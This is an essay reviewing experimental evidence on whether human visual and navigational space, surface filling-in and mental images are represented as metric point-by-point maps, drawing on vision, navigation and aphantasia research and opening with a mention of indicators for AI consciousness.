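Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of indicators for AI consciousness in 2023 and updated it in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). An indicator is a feature that should make us think an AI system is more likely to be conscious, if a certain scientific theory is on the right track. One indicator on the list is "sparse and smooth coding" that generates a quality space. Coding is sparse if only a few units respond to any one stimulus, and smooth if a small change in the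 stimulus produces a small change in the response. Smooth coding therefore makes the system's states reflect how alike stimuli are.

The indicator comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory, developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and others. The theory also requires a mechanism that distinguishes perceptual signals about the world from noise and imagination, which Butlin and colleagues list as a separate indicator. They don't treat any single indicator as proof of consciousness.

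This indicator is easy to satisfy on its own. If we extended the bank of tuned units from six to a hundred, at most four would respond to any one dot, and moving the dot slightly would change their responses only slightly. A spreadsheet could calculate these responses. The indicator also doesn't require similarities to match real distances, so a vision network could satisfy it with a representation of space as warped as the one Roth found in early visual cortex.

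## Is perceived space metric?

Sereno and colleagues asked how well neurons in LIP and AIT preserve distances. Psychologists can ask a similar question about a person's perception as a whole. They have people judge distances, angles and shapes, then check whether a single set of distances is consistent with all the answers.

A set of distances is metric, even if inaccurate, when it follows a few rules: the distance from a place to itself is zero, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and the direct distance between them is never longer than a detour through C. Distances on a stretched rubber map or a curved surface can follow all these rules, so large errors don't show that people lack a metric map. To show that, researchers need judgements that contradict one another so badly that no metric map, however distorted, could produce them all.

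Such contradictions are most problematic for Lehar, because his Gestalt Bubble gives each object one place, even though it compresses infinite distance into a bounded volume. Pylyshyn and O'Regan can accept inconsistent judgements more easily, because neither thinks that people consult a complete internal model of the scene.

### Measuring visual space

The oldest method uses "alleys" of small lights in a dark room. In one task, an observer adjusts two rows of lights until they look straight and parallel. In another, the observer makes every pair of lights look as far apart as the most distant pair. On a flat plane, both tasks have the same answer. Early in the twentieth century, Walter Blumenfeld found that people's settings differed between the two tasks, with the rows set for equal width usually lying outside the rows set to look parallel. In the 1940s, the mathematician Rudolf Luneburg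 explained this by proposing that visual space is hyperbolic, meaning it curves like a saddle. A hyperbolic space still has a definite distance between any two points, so perceived space is still metric in Luneburg's theory.

Jan Koenderink and colleagues later had people in an open field either find the point midway between two others or turn a remote pointer towards a target. The two tasks gave visual space curvatures of opposite signs, as Svarverud, Gilson and Glennerster (2012) recount in *A Demonstration of ‘Broken’ Visual Space*. A single space can't curve both ways at the same place. But each task could also add its own errors when people use their spatial map to respond, and Koenderink's group did not consider the evidence against a single visual space conclusive.

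In other experiments, people match an object's depth to its width, or adjust one surface until its shape matches another's. James Todd and others found that people often judge depth as if the scene were stretched or squeezed along the line of sight. Suppose a box 10 centimetres wide and 10 deep looks 15 centimetres deep. Its parallel edges still look parallel, and the midpoint of each edge still looks like the midpoint. But the diagonal across the top, which runs at 45 degrees to the front edge, seems to run at about 56 degrees. The properties that such a stretch leaves unchanged make up an object's *affine structure*, and people tend to judge them better than lengths and angles.

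If the stretch in depth were always the same, people would still have a metric map with the wrong scale for depth. But Norman and Todd note in *The perception of 3-D structure from contradictory optical patterns* that a surface's perceived slant or curvature depends on the direction in which it slants or curves, which a uniform stretch wouldn't cause. Svarverud and colleagues also cite work on illusions by Jeroen Smeets and others, in which the order of people's judgements affected the results in a way that no affine distortion could explain.

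### The expanding room

If a room becomes four times larger in every direction around a single viewpoint, the image at that viewpoint stays the same, because each brick is four times as big and four times as far away. In *Humans ignore motion and stereo cues in favour of a fictional stable world* (Glennerster, Tcheang and colleagues, 2006), people wearing a headset walked through a virtual room that changed size in this way. The differences between the two eyes' views, and the way the view shifted with each step, gave correct information about the change, but people didn't notice it and made large errors when they compared the sizes of objects.

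This result is striking but isn't strong evidence against a metric map. A map could have all the proportions right but no fixed scale, like an architect's plan without a scale bar. Such a map would be the same before and after the expansion. Linton, in *Do We See Scale?*, argues that the supposed visual cues to absolute distance are ineffective, indicate only relative distance, or depend on knowledge. If he is right, people should miss the change. *Does vision extract absolute distance from vergence?* adds that the experiments covered distances from 75 centimetres to 3 metres, although *vergence*, the inward turn of the eyes, should be most informative within arm's reach.

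Svarverud and colleagues therefore used the room to look for contradictions. Six participants swayed from side to side while comparing the distances of two red squares, shown one after the other. Both squares initially filled the same visual angle, so their size in the image didn't show which was nearer. Squares A and C appeared in the small room, and squares B and D in the large one. A and B were in the middle of the room, and C was near a wall. The researchers found the distances at which the squares in each pair looked equally far away, and used these matches to connect A to D by two routes.

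| Route | Squares compared | Did the room grow? | Average error (arcminutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | A and B | Yes | 59.0 |
| Through B | B and D | No | 10.5 |
| Through C | A and C | No | −2.2 |
| Through C | C and D | Yes | 88.9 |

The errors are in sixtieths of a degree of vergence, and a positive error means that the second square had to be farther away than the first to look equally distant. They add up to about 70 along the route through B and 87 along the route through C. In all 13 sets of measurements, D had to be farther away to match A through C than through B. If we put D between those two distances, the comparisons through B imply that it looks farther away than A, but those through C imply that it looks nearer.

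No map that gives each square one place can produce both results. Using different distorted maps for the small and large rooms doesn't help, because the two chains of matches should still end at the same distance.

Svarverud and colleagues explain the contradiction by proposing that, when people compare two squares, they combine each square's physical distance with its position relative to the room, and rely more on the room when the square is near a wall. In an earlier experiment, the estimated weight given to the room was 0.08 in the middle and 0.42 near the wall. These weights predicted that the vergence angle of D would be 0.73 times as large when matched through C as when matched through B. The measured ratio was 0.77.

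This is the strongest evidence here against a fixed map, but a map that changes over time could still explain it. Suppose people remember the first square on a map whose walls move outwards as the virtual room grows. If remembered objects near the walls move with them more than objects in the middle do, the map could be consistent at every moment and still produce the contradictory matches. Ruling this out would require showing the contradiction among objects that are all visible at once.

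### What could replace coordinates

In *Perception and action without 3D coordinate frames*, Glennerster and Stazicker propose that the brain has no general three-dimensional map of the scene around a person. They accept that people see individual objects as having height, width and depth, and that the brain might build a larger map for some special tasks. But they deny that everyday perception and action require one set of axes for the whole scene. In their account, the brain repeats the following cycle.

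1. The current activity of all the neurons that might affect the next action forms a long list of numbers. It includes signals from the senses and signals about the person's task or goal.
2. The strengths of connections between neurons store many other lists of the same length, each representing a familiar situation.
3. The brain compares the current list with each stored list by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The stored list with the highest total wins.
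4. The winning list triggers its associated output, which is often a movement.
5. The movement changes what the senses receive. This gives a new current list, which the brain can check against what it expected.

A very small version could work for the cup and the lamp. The four entries in each list stand for "looking at the cup", "looking at the lamp", "wanting the cup" and "wanting the lamp". Someone who is looking at the cup and wants to look at the lamp has the list 1, 0, 0, 1.

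| Stored list | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | Turn the eyes right to the lamp | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | Keep looking at the cup | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | Turn the eyes left to the cup | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | Keep looking at the lamp | 1 |

When the eyes turn right, the current list becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the system selects the last row. Nothing in this system specifies where the cup or the lamp is in the room. The stored situations form a network, or *graph*, in which movements connect one view to another.

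The same scheme can cover shape and distance. A person sees a cube when each head movement brings the view that the stored network leads them to expect. If the same views came in a random order, the person wouldn't see a cube. Perceived distance depends on how the angles between objects change as the head moves. The angles between stars stay the same wherever we walk, which indicates that they are very far away.

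A network like this could become very large, since 100 objects allow 9,900 shifts of gaze from one to another. Glennerster and Stazicker suggest that people store features in groups, so that they can first find the right group and then the feature within it. Comparing distances is a harder problem. Svarverud and colleagues concede that networks of views don't readily show which of two objects is nearer, and this is the judgement their participants made. Glennerster and Stazicker answer that changing angles carry this information, but the process that turns those angles into an answer for any pair of objects still has to be worked out.

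They also acknowledge that matching lists doesn't exclude coordinates, since the lists could contain them. The proposal's distinctive claim is therefore the negative one, and they describe a test that could refute it. In their test, a person looks at one point while a moving pattern to the side tires the neurons that respond to it. The person then turns their head while still looking at the same point. If the aftereffect were tied to a position relative to the head, although the head was irrelevant to the task, the brain would seem to be building a head-centred map automatically.

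### Walking through wormholes

A person walking through a building can't see most of it at once, so a mental map of it would have to combine many separate views. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues tested whether people build such a map by having them learn a virtual hedge maze that no flat map could represent correctly. The maze was 11 metres across and contained eight objects and two invisible "wormholes". Each wormhole moved people 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned the virtual scene by 90 degrees. The views at both ends matched, so people seemed to themselves to be walking down an ordinary corridor.

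People learned the wormhole maze as easily as an ordinary one. Then the walls disappeared, and they had to walk straight from one object to another. The average error was 4 degrees in the ordinary maze and 37 degrees in the wormhole maze, in the direction the wormhole would suggest. Following the wormhole completely would have produced an error of 45 degrees. Random errors in a correct map can't explain this, because they would fall on both sides of the true direction. In a second experiment, people seemed to remember some objects in reversed order, with an object to the left of its neighbour remembered as being on the right. Only one of its 11 participants reported noticing anything odd.

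Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a *labelled graph*, a network of places with approximate path lengths and turning angles but no shared coordinates. Such a graph could put A 3 metres from B, B 4 metres from C, and A 8 metres from C. No flat map can show all three distances, because the detour from A to C through B would be shorter than the direct path. People do seem to use the lengths. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014), when several paths passed through the same number of junctions, people took the shortest on 63 per cent of correct trials and the others on 22 per cent.

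But a maze that has no correct flat map can still have a best approximate one. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, built one by giving each corner a position and adjusting the positions to fit the distances and angles along the corridors as closely as possible. The map was badly distorted but consistent. It predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the labelled graph did. Its average error was 15 degrees in the first experiment and 2 degrees in the second, compared with 12 and 6 degrees for the graph, and neither difference was statistically significant. The map can also account for the objects that seemed to have changed places, because it can put them in the wrong order.

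Baumann and Mallot prefer the map partly because it needs 82 numbers where the graph needs 162. This is weaker support than it seems, because they derived both sets of numbers from the maze rather than fitting them to people's answers. Their procedure also found two possible maps, and they used the one that predicted people's behaviour better, although the other fitted the maze's distances and angles more closely. Their result shows that the shortcuts are compatible with a distorted map, but it does not show that people have such a map.

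Glennerster (2020), in *Pointing errors in non-metric virtual environments*, reached a different conclusion using another wormhole experiment. A model that let regions of a distorted map rotate independently fitted people's pointing better than a distorted map alone. However, this model includes the distorted map as a special case, so its extra freedom would help it fit even if people had an ordinary distorted map. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people could usually choose the shortest route through an impossible maze, even though people in an earlier study had pointed very badly in it. Their choices at junctions also depended on whether the same choice had led to a target before, as we'd expect if they partly relied on stored situations and actions.

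Evidence for a consistent map comes from a simpler impossible building. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, had 32 people explore two virtual rooms that overlapped by a metre, and another 32 explore an ordinary version. When people who had seen the overlapping rooms arranged the objects on a plan, their layout was close to that of two ordinary rooms side by side. They also remembered the rectangles formed by the objects as nearly square. But the plan was flat, which may have encouraged people to produce a layout that was physically possible. The pointing results are less clear. For directions that were opposite in the two layouts, someone who relied entirely on the ordinary layout should have been wrong by nearly 180 degrees. The average error was 82 degrees, close to what random pointing would give.

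Peer, Brunec and colleagues suggest in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* that the same person may have both kinds of representation and use them in different environments. This would fit the difference between two open rooms and a maze in which people see one object at a time. It would also make the dispute harder to settle, because a result from one environment would be weak evidence about another.

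### Do grid cells provide a metric?

*Grid cells* are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. When a rat runs around an empty box about a metre wide, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Many researchers have thought that the brain uses this pattern to measure distance, much as we use the lines on graph paper.

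Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023), in *Are grid cells used for navigation?*, argue that the firing pattern of grid cells can't provide a metric across a whole natural environment. The pattern warps at the narrow end of a trapezoid-shaped box, and some of the places where a cell fires shift towards food or shelter. In a box divided into compartments, the pattern breaks into separate patterns that repeat in similar-looking compartments. It also drifts as the animal moves away from a wall and resets when the animal returns. The distance it gives from a place to the wall may therefore differ from the distance back, but a metric requires the two to be equal.

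Warping alone would be compatible with a distorted map, but the drift and repeated patterns are more serious problems for a map because they could give one place several positions or several places the same position. Ginosar and colleagues suggest that grid cells may instead measure only nearby space, measure space as it matters for the animal's actions, or mark important places. A measure of nearby space would suit a labelled graph, which needs local distances but no shared coordinates. Baumann and Mallot, however, cite reports that grid patterns spread across compartments as animals gain experience, which suggests the brain can gradually join local maps. None of this directly shows whether the space people see is metric, since grid cells might help an animal find its way without determining how a room looks.

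### Reaching and walking with closed eyes

People can pick up a cup without feeling around for it. They can also look at a target several metres away, close their eyes and walk to it with little average error. Defenders of metric representation argue that these actions require accurate distances. If so, the errors in matching and pointing tasks might come from how people make those judgements. Baumann and Mallot similarly argue that people can draw biased conclusions from a consistent map in memory.

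*The Use of Virtual Reality in Psychology* reports that many studies have found that judgements of distance differ from actions such as reaching. But accurate actions don't require a map of the whole scene. A stored connection between a view of a cup and the right arm movement would be enough for reaching. Walking with closed eyes is better evidence of a map, especially when people set off in another direction and turn towards the target only later, because they can't replay a practised movement. Even then, they need to keep track of only the target's direction and distance, not consistent distances among all the other objects in the room.

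Virtual reality may also exaggerate the errors. *Measuring egocentric distance perception in virtual reality* reports that people underestimated distances by 23 per cent in a photorealistic virtual scene but only 4 per cent in the real world. Svarverud and colleagues reply that their participants made small errors when the virtual room stayed the same size. This addresses the general concern about headsets, but does not rule out that the brain handles an expanding room in an unusual way.

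A better test would use a difference between graphs and maps that Baumann and Mallot point out. In a labelled graph, each path length is stored separately, so correcting one doesn't change the others. In a metric map, moving one place changes its distance from every other place. Researchers could let people learn an ordinary maze, secretly lengthen one corridor and have them walk only that corridor again. They could then test shortcuts between other places, choosing pairs for which the shortest learned path avoids the changed corridor. If those shortcuts shifted as they would in a map, this would be evidence that people had combined the distances into one, even a badly distorted one.

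## Are surfaces and mental images represented point by point?

The experiments with mazes and expanding rooms tested distances between objects, so they don't show how the brain represents the area inside an object's edges, such as the plain white side of a cup. Lehar expects a separate value for every point of that surface, while Dennett thinks an outline and a label could be enough. The same disagreement applies to mental images. Someone who closes their eyes and pictures the cup may be using a spatial map of it, or may just know what it would look like.

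### Spreading or labelling

When someone looks at a grey disc on white paper, many neurons in early visual areas respond strongly to the disc's edge and only weakly to its uniform interior. In *isomorphic* filling-in, the edge signals trigger activity that spreads inwards across a retinotopic map, from neuron to neighbouring neuron, until the neurons for the whole interior signal the same grey. In *symbolic* filling-in, as Dennett describes it, the brain represents the disc with an outline and a label. The label can be outside the map, so the neurons for the interior don't need to signal grey.

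If activity spreads inward from the edge, it should reach the middle of the disc last and take longer to fill a large disc than a small one. Illusions that change how a surface looks without changing the light from it provide another test. The interior neurons should follow the change in appearance if the map fills in. If the brain uses a label, they should keep following the light, and the edge signals or some area outside the map should change instead. A third possibility is that a higher area sends the colour back to the whole interior at once, which would fill in the map without anything spreading across it.

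Grossberg's model is the most detailed version of the spreading account. *The resonant brain* describes some cells in V2, the retinotopic area next to the primary visual cortex (V1), as representing boundaries and others as representing surface colours. In the model, a colour spreads in all directions across the surface cells until it meets a boundary. In neon colour spreading, the boundaries of the coloured lines have gaps at the line ends, so the colour flows out through them and stops at the illusory outline around the lines.

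### The speed of brightness

In 1991, Michael Paradiso and Ken Nakayama looked for signs that perceived brightness spreads across a surface. They flashed a uniformly bright disc and followed it with a thin circle that fell inside the disc's outline. If the circle came at the right moment, the area inside it looked dark, as if the circle had blocked a signal travelling from the disc's edge to its middle. The further the circle was from the edge, the later it could appear and still have this effect. Paradiso and Nakayama estimated that brightness travels inwards at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second. At that speed it would cover five degrees, about the width of three fingers at arm's length, in 33 to 46 milliseconds.

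These delays are consistent with spreading but don't prove it. Neurons that respond to large areas might just be slower than neurons that respond to small ones, and the circle might interrupt the slower neurons. Later experiments found that masking is stronger when the mask has the same orientation in depth as the surface, so at least part of the process seems to use the brain's estimate of the three-dimensional layout.

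Recordings from the cortex give the spreading account some support for brightness but not for colour. In 2015, Zweig and colleagues used a voltage-sensitive dye to measure activity across V1 in monkeys viewing uniform squares up to eight degrees wide. At first, the edges of the larger squares produced much more activity than their centres. When the squares were black or white, activity at the centre then rose, more slowly for larger squares, and partly closed the gap. When they were red, green or blue, the centre did not fill in during the 300 milliseconds the square was shown. If monkeys see these coloured squares as uniform, as we do, then seeing a uniform colour does not require uniform activity across V1.

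### Neurons inside a fading hole

Ramachandran and Gregory (1991), in *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision*, introduced a way to study much slower filling-in. A person stares at a fixed point while a small grey square sits off to one side on a background of twinkling dots. After several seconds the square disappears and the dots seem to cover its place. The square is called an "artificial scotoma", after the medical term for a blind area in the visual field.

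De Weerd, Gattass and colleagues (1995), in *Responses of cells in monkey visual cortex during perceptual filling-in*, recorded from monkeys looking at a textured field with a hole in it. Neurons in V2 and V3 (another retinotopic area) whose receptive fields lay over the hole fired weakly at first. Over several seconds, their firing rose towards the level that unbroken texture produced, taking about as long as people need to see such a hole fill in. Neurons in V1 did not show this rise.

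This is evidence for activity at the right place on a map and at about the right time, but not for its having spread from the edges, because a gradual rise inside the hole could have other causes. De Weerd and colleagues themselves suggested that inhibition in these areas weakens over time. The monkeys also didn't report what they saw, so the match in timing depends on assuming that they see the illusion as people do.

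When a texture with a hole in it suddenly disappears, people see a ghostly patch of texture where the hole had been. In *The Lingering Effects of an Artificial Blind Spot*, Morgan, McEwan and Solomon (2007) tested whether this patch behaves like a real texture by putting real patches on top of it and measuring how well people could tell differences in contrast. The results depended on the strength of both the ghostly texture and the real one, as if both contributed to the same signal. The effect also transferred from one eye to the other, so it arises in the cortex, not the retina. A label for "more texture here" does not obviously explain why a real texture there becomes harder or easier to judge.

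### Churchland and Ramachandran on the blind spot

In the early 1990s, Patricia Churchland and Vilayanur Ramachandran replied to Dennett in *Filling in: Why Dennett is Wrong*, arguing that the brain does more than ignore the blind spot or conclude that nothing unusual is there. In one demonstration, a person with one eye closed looks at several yellow rings, one of which surrounds the blind spot. That ring looks like a solid disc and stands out at once from the others. They also described a patient with damage to the visual cortex who saw two misaligned line segments, one above and one below his blind area. Over several seconds, the segments seemed to drift into line and join.

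The demonstrations are good evidence that filling-in affects vision itself and isn't just a conclusion people draw afterwards, but they don't show that it happens point by point. The brain could attach the label "yellow disc" early enough for the disc to stand out, and a slow drift could be a slow change in a coded position. *Ships in the night* (1996), an assessment of the exchange, traces weaknesses in Dennett's case to his attempt to reconcile a philosophy of what persons experience with a science of the processes inside them. Churchland and Ramachandran's evidence is mostly about those processes.

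They could also cite neural evidence. Earlier recordings had found V1 cells that responded when a bar extended across the blind spot on both sides. In 2000, Hidehiko Komatsu and colleagues reported that, in three awake macaques, some neurons in the same region of V1 responded to surfaces large enough to cover the blind spot and cause filling-in. Azzi, Gattass and colleagues (2015) reported in *Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1* that a single long bar moving through the area could also activate neurons in the blind-spot region of capuchin monkeys. They suggest that the signals came from outside the region over long-range connections.

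These responses contradict Dennett's claim that the brain has nothing to report there. But Komatsu's neurons don't look much like cells in a bit-map. They were mostly in the deep layers of the cortex, and many had receptive fields that extended well beyond the blind spot. A point-by-point representation would need neurons with small receptive fields, each signalling the colour at its own location.

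People may also differ from monkeys, or the methods may pick up different signals. *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot* describes an fMRI study in which bars moved across the blind spot. No participant reported seeing the bars split in two, yet the part of V1 that corresponds to the blind spot showed no response. This suggests that this kind of filling-in depends on areas beyond V1. But fMRI averages over many neurons, and it could miss a few active ones in the deep layers.

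Feedback could explain why the active neurons are in those layers. *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception in the human early visual cortex* notes that connections from higher areas end mainly in the superficial and deep layers of early visual cortex. *Predictive Coding*, a modelling paper, attributes filling-in at the blind spot to such connections. In its model, higher areas constantly predict what lower areas should receive, and signals from the eye normally correct errors in these predictions. No signals come from the blind spot, so the prediction there goes uncorrected.

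What people see in the blind spot does seem to depend on the spatial layout of its surroundings. The blind spot is about six degrees wide and eight high, large enough to hold more than one colour. In *Asymmetrical color filling-in from the nasal to the temporal side*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2014) surrounded it with a ring whose two halves had different colours. The colour on the side nearer the nose typically filled about three quarters of the area. A single label for the whole region can't produce this, although two labels and a dividing line could. Sound can also affect what people see there. *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* reports that when two flashes came with three beeps, people could see an extra flash, even across the blind spot. Nothing at the edge of the blind spot specifies that flash, so spreading from edges can't be the only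 way the brain supplies missing content.

### Colour that changes when the light does not

Colours can also fill in when someone holds their gaze still. A coloured disc off to one side gradually appears to take on the colour around it, and behavioural tests suggest that monkeys see this too. Von der Heydt, Friedman and Zhou (2003), in *Searching for the neural mechanisms of color filling-in*, recorded from V1 and V2 in monkeys during the illusion. Neurons with receptive fields inside the disc kept signalling its physical colour, but the responses of neurons at its edge faded. The symbolic account predicts this, because losing the edge would let the colour label of the surroundings apply to the disc.

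Frans Cornelissen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from human fMRI in 2006. They kept the light from a surface constant and changed its surroundings, so that the surface seemed to become lighter, darker or differently coloured. Activity in the parts of V1 and V2 that map the surface showed no matching change. However, responses to an edge can extend far from it, and the researchers suggested that earlier studies may have mistaken these responses for signals about the surface's brightness.

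Other studies had conflicting results. In 1996, Andrew Rossi and colleagues found neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex that followed the apparent brightness of a patch when only its surroundings changed. In 2004, Yuka Sasaki and Takeo Watanabe reported activity in human V1 that matched neon colour spreading, the illusion in Dennett's example. *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception* lists many more experiments that found retinotopic signals for the brightness, colour or texture people saw, and several from which researchers concluded that early visual cortex plays no part. Weil and Rees (2011), in *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, describe filling-in as a varied group of effects, and nobody yet knows whether they share a mechanism.

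Even a signal at every point wouldn't establish that the colour had spread there from neighbouring points. In his thesis, Wu studied illusions, based on Julian Stanczak's paintings, in which colour appears to spread among patches separated by gaps. A simple flow across a map would have to cross those gaps. Wu argued that the colour instead follows surfaces the brain has already identified across the whole image.

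### A test for spreading in 2026

Levinson, Waitt and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical brain dynamics supporting visual perceptual transitions*, looked for the spreading directly. Their 29 participants stared at the centre of a grey disc surrounded by purple. In 86 per cent of trials, the two colours seemed to merge into one after an average of about eight seconds. The disc flickered 64 times per second and the surroundings 56 times, too fast for anyone to notice. Magnetic recordings from outside the head could pick up both rhythms, so the researchers could distinguish brain responses to the disc from responses to the surroundings.

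If signals from the surroundings spread into the disc's part of the map, the 56-per-second rhythm should grow there, and the opposite should happen outside. The two rhythms might also interact and produce a new one at their difference, eight cycles per second. Neither happened. Shortly before people reported the merger, both rhythms became stronger in both parts of the map, and activity at eight cycles per second fell. The stronger rhythms also stayed closely in step with the flicker, whereas signals passing from neuron to neuron should have picked up varying delays.

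Levinson and colleagues interpret the increase as a loss of inhibition that makes the boundary unstable. They also found that certain rhythms in the motor cortex dropped about a second before each report, which they take as a sign that the brain was deciding there was no longer a boundary. People pressed a button to report the merger, so preparing to move could explain some of this drop. But the drop was earlier and partly stronger than in control trials with the same button press.

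The results are evidence against activity spreading sideways from signals that arrive from the eye. Levinson and colleagues acknowledge that feedback could still fill in the map. The two tagged signals could also have travelled through separate networks without interacting. And the tags only follow neurons that can keep up with the flicker, so slower colour signals might have spread undetected.

Nobody has found the slow spread of colour that Dennett said would impress him, even in tests that could have shown it. The closest results are Paradiso and Nakayama's delays and the slow rise at the centre of black and white squares, which both concern brightness. But neurons inside an artificial scotoma change their firing, and V1 neurons in the blind-spot region respond. So a label with no activity in the filled region isn't a good general account of filling-in either.

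### Scanning an imagined island

Mental images make it easier to separate the map from the input, because no light comes from an imagined object. In 1978, Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser had people memorize a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a tree. The participants closed their eyes, pictured the map and concentrated on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The 21 distances between landmarks ranged from 2 to 19 centimetres, and the time increased almost exactly linearly with distance.

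Kosslyn's explanation was that people shift their attention across an inner map that preserves distances. In another version of the experiment, people only had to decide whether the second landmark was on the island, without using the image, and distance made no difference. Kosslyn took this as evidence that the effect of distance comes from the image and not from a list of linked facts.

Pylyshyn thought that people were following the instructions by acting out what looking across a real map would be like. They know that a speck moving at a steady speed takes longer to go further, so they wait longer before pressing the button. If so, the timing comes from their knowledge of specks and maps and isn't evidence of the image's format. He and a colleague tested this by asking people to imagine a light going out at one place on a map and coming on at another. Distance no longer affected the time,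 although the imagined map was the same.

Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker ran an experiment without telling people to scan or imagine anything. They showed a pattern of dots, took it away, then showed an arrow on the empty screen and asked whether it pointed to where one of the dots had been. People still took longer when the dot was further from the arrow. Pylyshyn replied that people could keep track of the dots' places on the visible screen and move their attention across the screen itself. That would explain the effect of distance without a map in the head, but it doesn't easily apply to the island experiment, in which people had their eyes closed.

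Reaction times can't settle whether mental images are represented point by point, because a program that changed a speck's coordinates one step at a time would produce the same linear increase in time with distance. In 1995, Kosslyn and his colleagues had people picture objects at different sizes with their eyes closed, and found that larger images activated parts of V1 that represent places further from the centre of gaze. Pylyshyn answered that activity in a map doesn't show that the map is the image. He pointed out that images seem to have depth, while the map in V1 is flat, and that some people with damage to visual cortex can still imagine things.

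### Seen and recalled positions in V1

In *Perception and memory have distinct spatial tuning properties in human visual cortex*, Favila, Kuhl and Winawer (2022) measured how closely activity during recall matches activity during vision. They trained nine people to associate four coloured dots with four patterns, which appeared 90 degrees apart on a circle around the centre of gaze. In the scanner, people either saw a pattern or recalled it when its coloured dot appeared. The researchers had already mapped which part of the visual field each bit of cortex represents, so they could plot both kinds of activity on the same circle.

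In every area they tested, activity during recall peaked at the correct place, but it was weaker than during vision and, in early areas, much more spread out. In V1, the peak's width at half its height was 38 degrees when people saw the pattern and 131 degrees when they recalled it, about 3.45 times as wide. The ratio was about 2 in V2 and 1.7 in V3, and in later areas the widths were nearly the same.

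Far from the pattern's location, V1 responded more during recall than during vision, so recall doesn't just produce a faint copy of vision. Favila and colleagues also added noise to the recordings from vision to test whether this would make them resemble recall. When they matched the noise to that in the recall data, none of the simulated V1 responses were as wide as those measured during recall.

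A likely cause is that signals travel in the opposite direction during recall. During vision, V1 receives precise signals from the eye, and later areas combine them over wider regions. During recall, V1 receives signals from those later areas, which have already lost the precision. A computer model with this arrangement reproduced the main pattern. *Generative Feedback Explains Distinct Brain Activity Codes for Seen and Mental Images* developed the same idea for imagery. In *Echoes of Vision*, Breedlove (2019) found that early areas during imagery behave more like higher areas during vision, both in their receptive fields and in how fine a pattern they respond to most strongly.

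Kosslyn was therefore right that the map in V1 takes part in recall and that position on it matters. But the recalled pattern covers more than a third of the circle, even though people had learned during training to tell the correct place from places only 15 degrees away. Both can be true because a broad pattern can still have a precise centre, as with the six tuned units. If the pattern represents position in this way, it is a distributed code on top of a map rather than a detailed picture.

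Other work shows that imagery doesn't rely only on these maps. *Scene Perception–Memory Pairing Extends to the Superior Parietal Cortex*, published in 2026, found that seeing a scene activated one retinotopic map in the parietal cortex, while remembering a place produced activity along the border of several others. Neuroscience News describes a study co-led by Doris Tsao that recorded from neurons in people as they looked at objects and then imagined them. The researchers described each object with a list of numbers from a deep vision network, and the same code explained the neurons' activity during both viewing and imagining. Such a code can specify what an object looks like without a separate element for each location.

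Computer programs can now also turn brain scans into pictures. Many of these programs use image generators that have learned what photographs usually look like. A sharp picture may therefore not show the mental image itself, because much of its sharpness may come from the generator. Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) released brain recordings of people imagining pictures to test programs trained on recordings of people seeing pictures. How well a program reconstructed seen pictures was a poor guide to how well it reconstructed imagined ones.

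### Attempted images without reported images

People with aphantasia say they can't, or can barely, form mental images. *Missing images* recounts that their pupils also contract less than other people's when they picture something bright, and that trying to imagine a pattern has less influence on what they see next. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that these people lack images rather than fail to notice them.

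In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues recorded activity in V1 while people with and without aphantasia tried to imagine striped patterns on one side of the visual field. A decoder could identify which pattern someone was trying to imagine about equally well in both groups. Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, said in UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) that people with aphantasia seem to have images of a sort, but that these are too weak or distorted to become conscious.

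However, the decodable signals in the aphantasic group were in the half of V1 on the same side as the imagined pattern, whereas patterns on one side of the visual field normally activate the opposite half. A decoder trained on the group's brain activity during vision also couldn't recognize the patterns they tried to imagine. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, concluded that these signals aren't unconscious images, because they lack the similarity to perception that imagery usually shows.

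Scholz and colleagues have the better interpretation of the data so far. The signals carry information about the pattern and lie within a retinotopic area, but they don't follow its map in the normal way. A decoder can detect almost any consistent difference between two states, including one related to effort or attention.

Memory experiments give similar results. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present*, people with strong and weak imagery briefly remembered visual patterns. Researchers could reconstruct the patterns from early visual cortex equally well in both groups, and the quality of the signals matched how accurately people remembered. In *Aphantasia*, a conference study of four people, three of them aphantasic, researchers could also decode the orientation of stripes that participants had seen or were remembering. People can therefore have visual information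 in early visual cortex, and perhaps use it, without reporting an image. But a stripe's orientation isn't a layout of places, and neither study shows that people keep a complete spatial map in mind without experiencing it.

### What this means for the four positions

If the same spatial map clearly occurred both with and without a mental image, Lehar would have a serious problem, because he holds that experience and brain state are two aspects of one thing. He would have to say that people with aphantasia have images they can't report, or that the relevant structure is somewhere else. The signals that Chang and colleagues found in people with aphantasia don't raise this problem, because they differ from those of people who have images. Lehar also never claimed that V1 contains the three-dimensional replica, and blurred activity in a flat map is a poor candidate for one.

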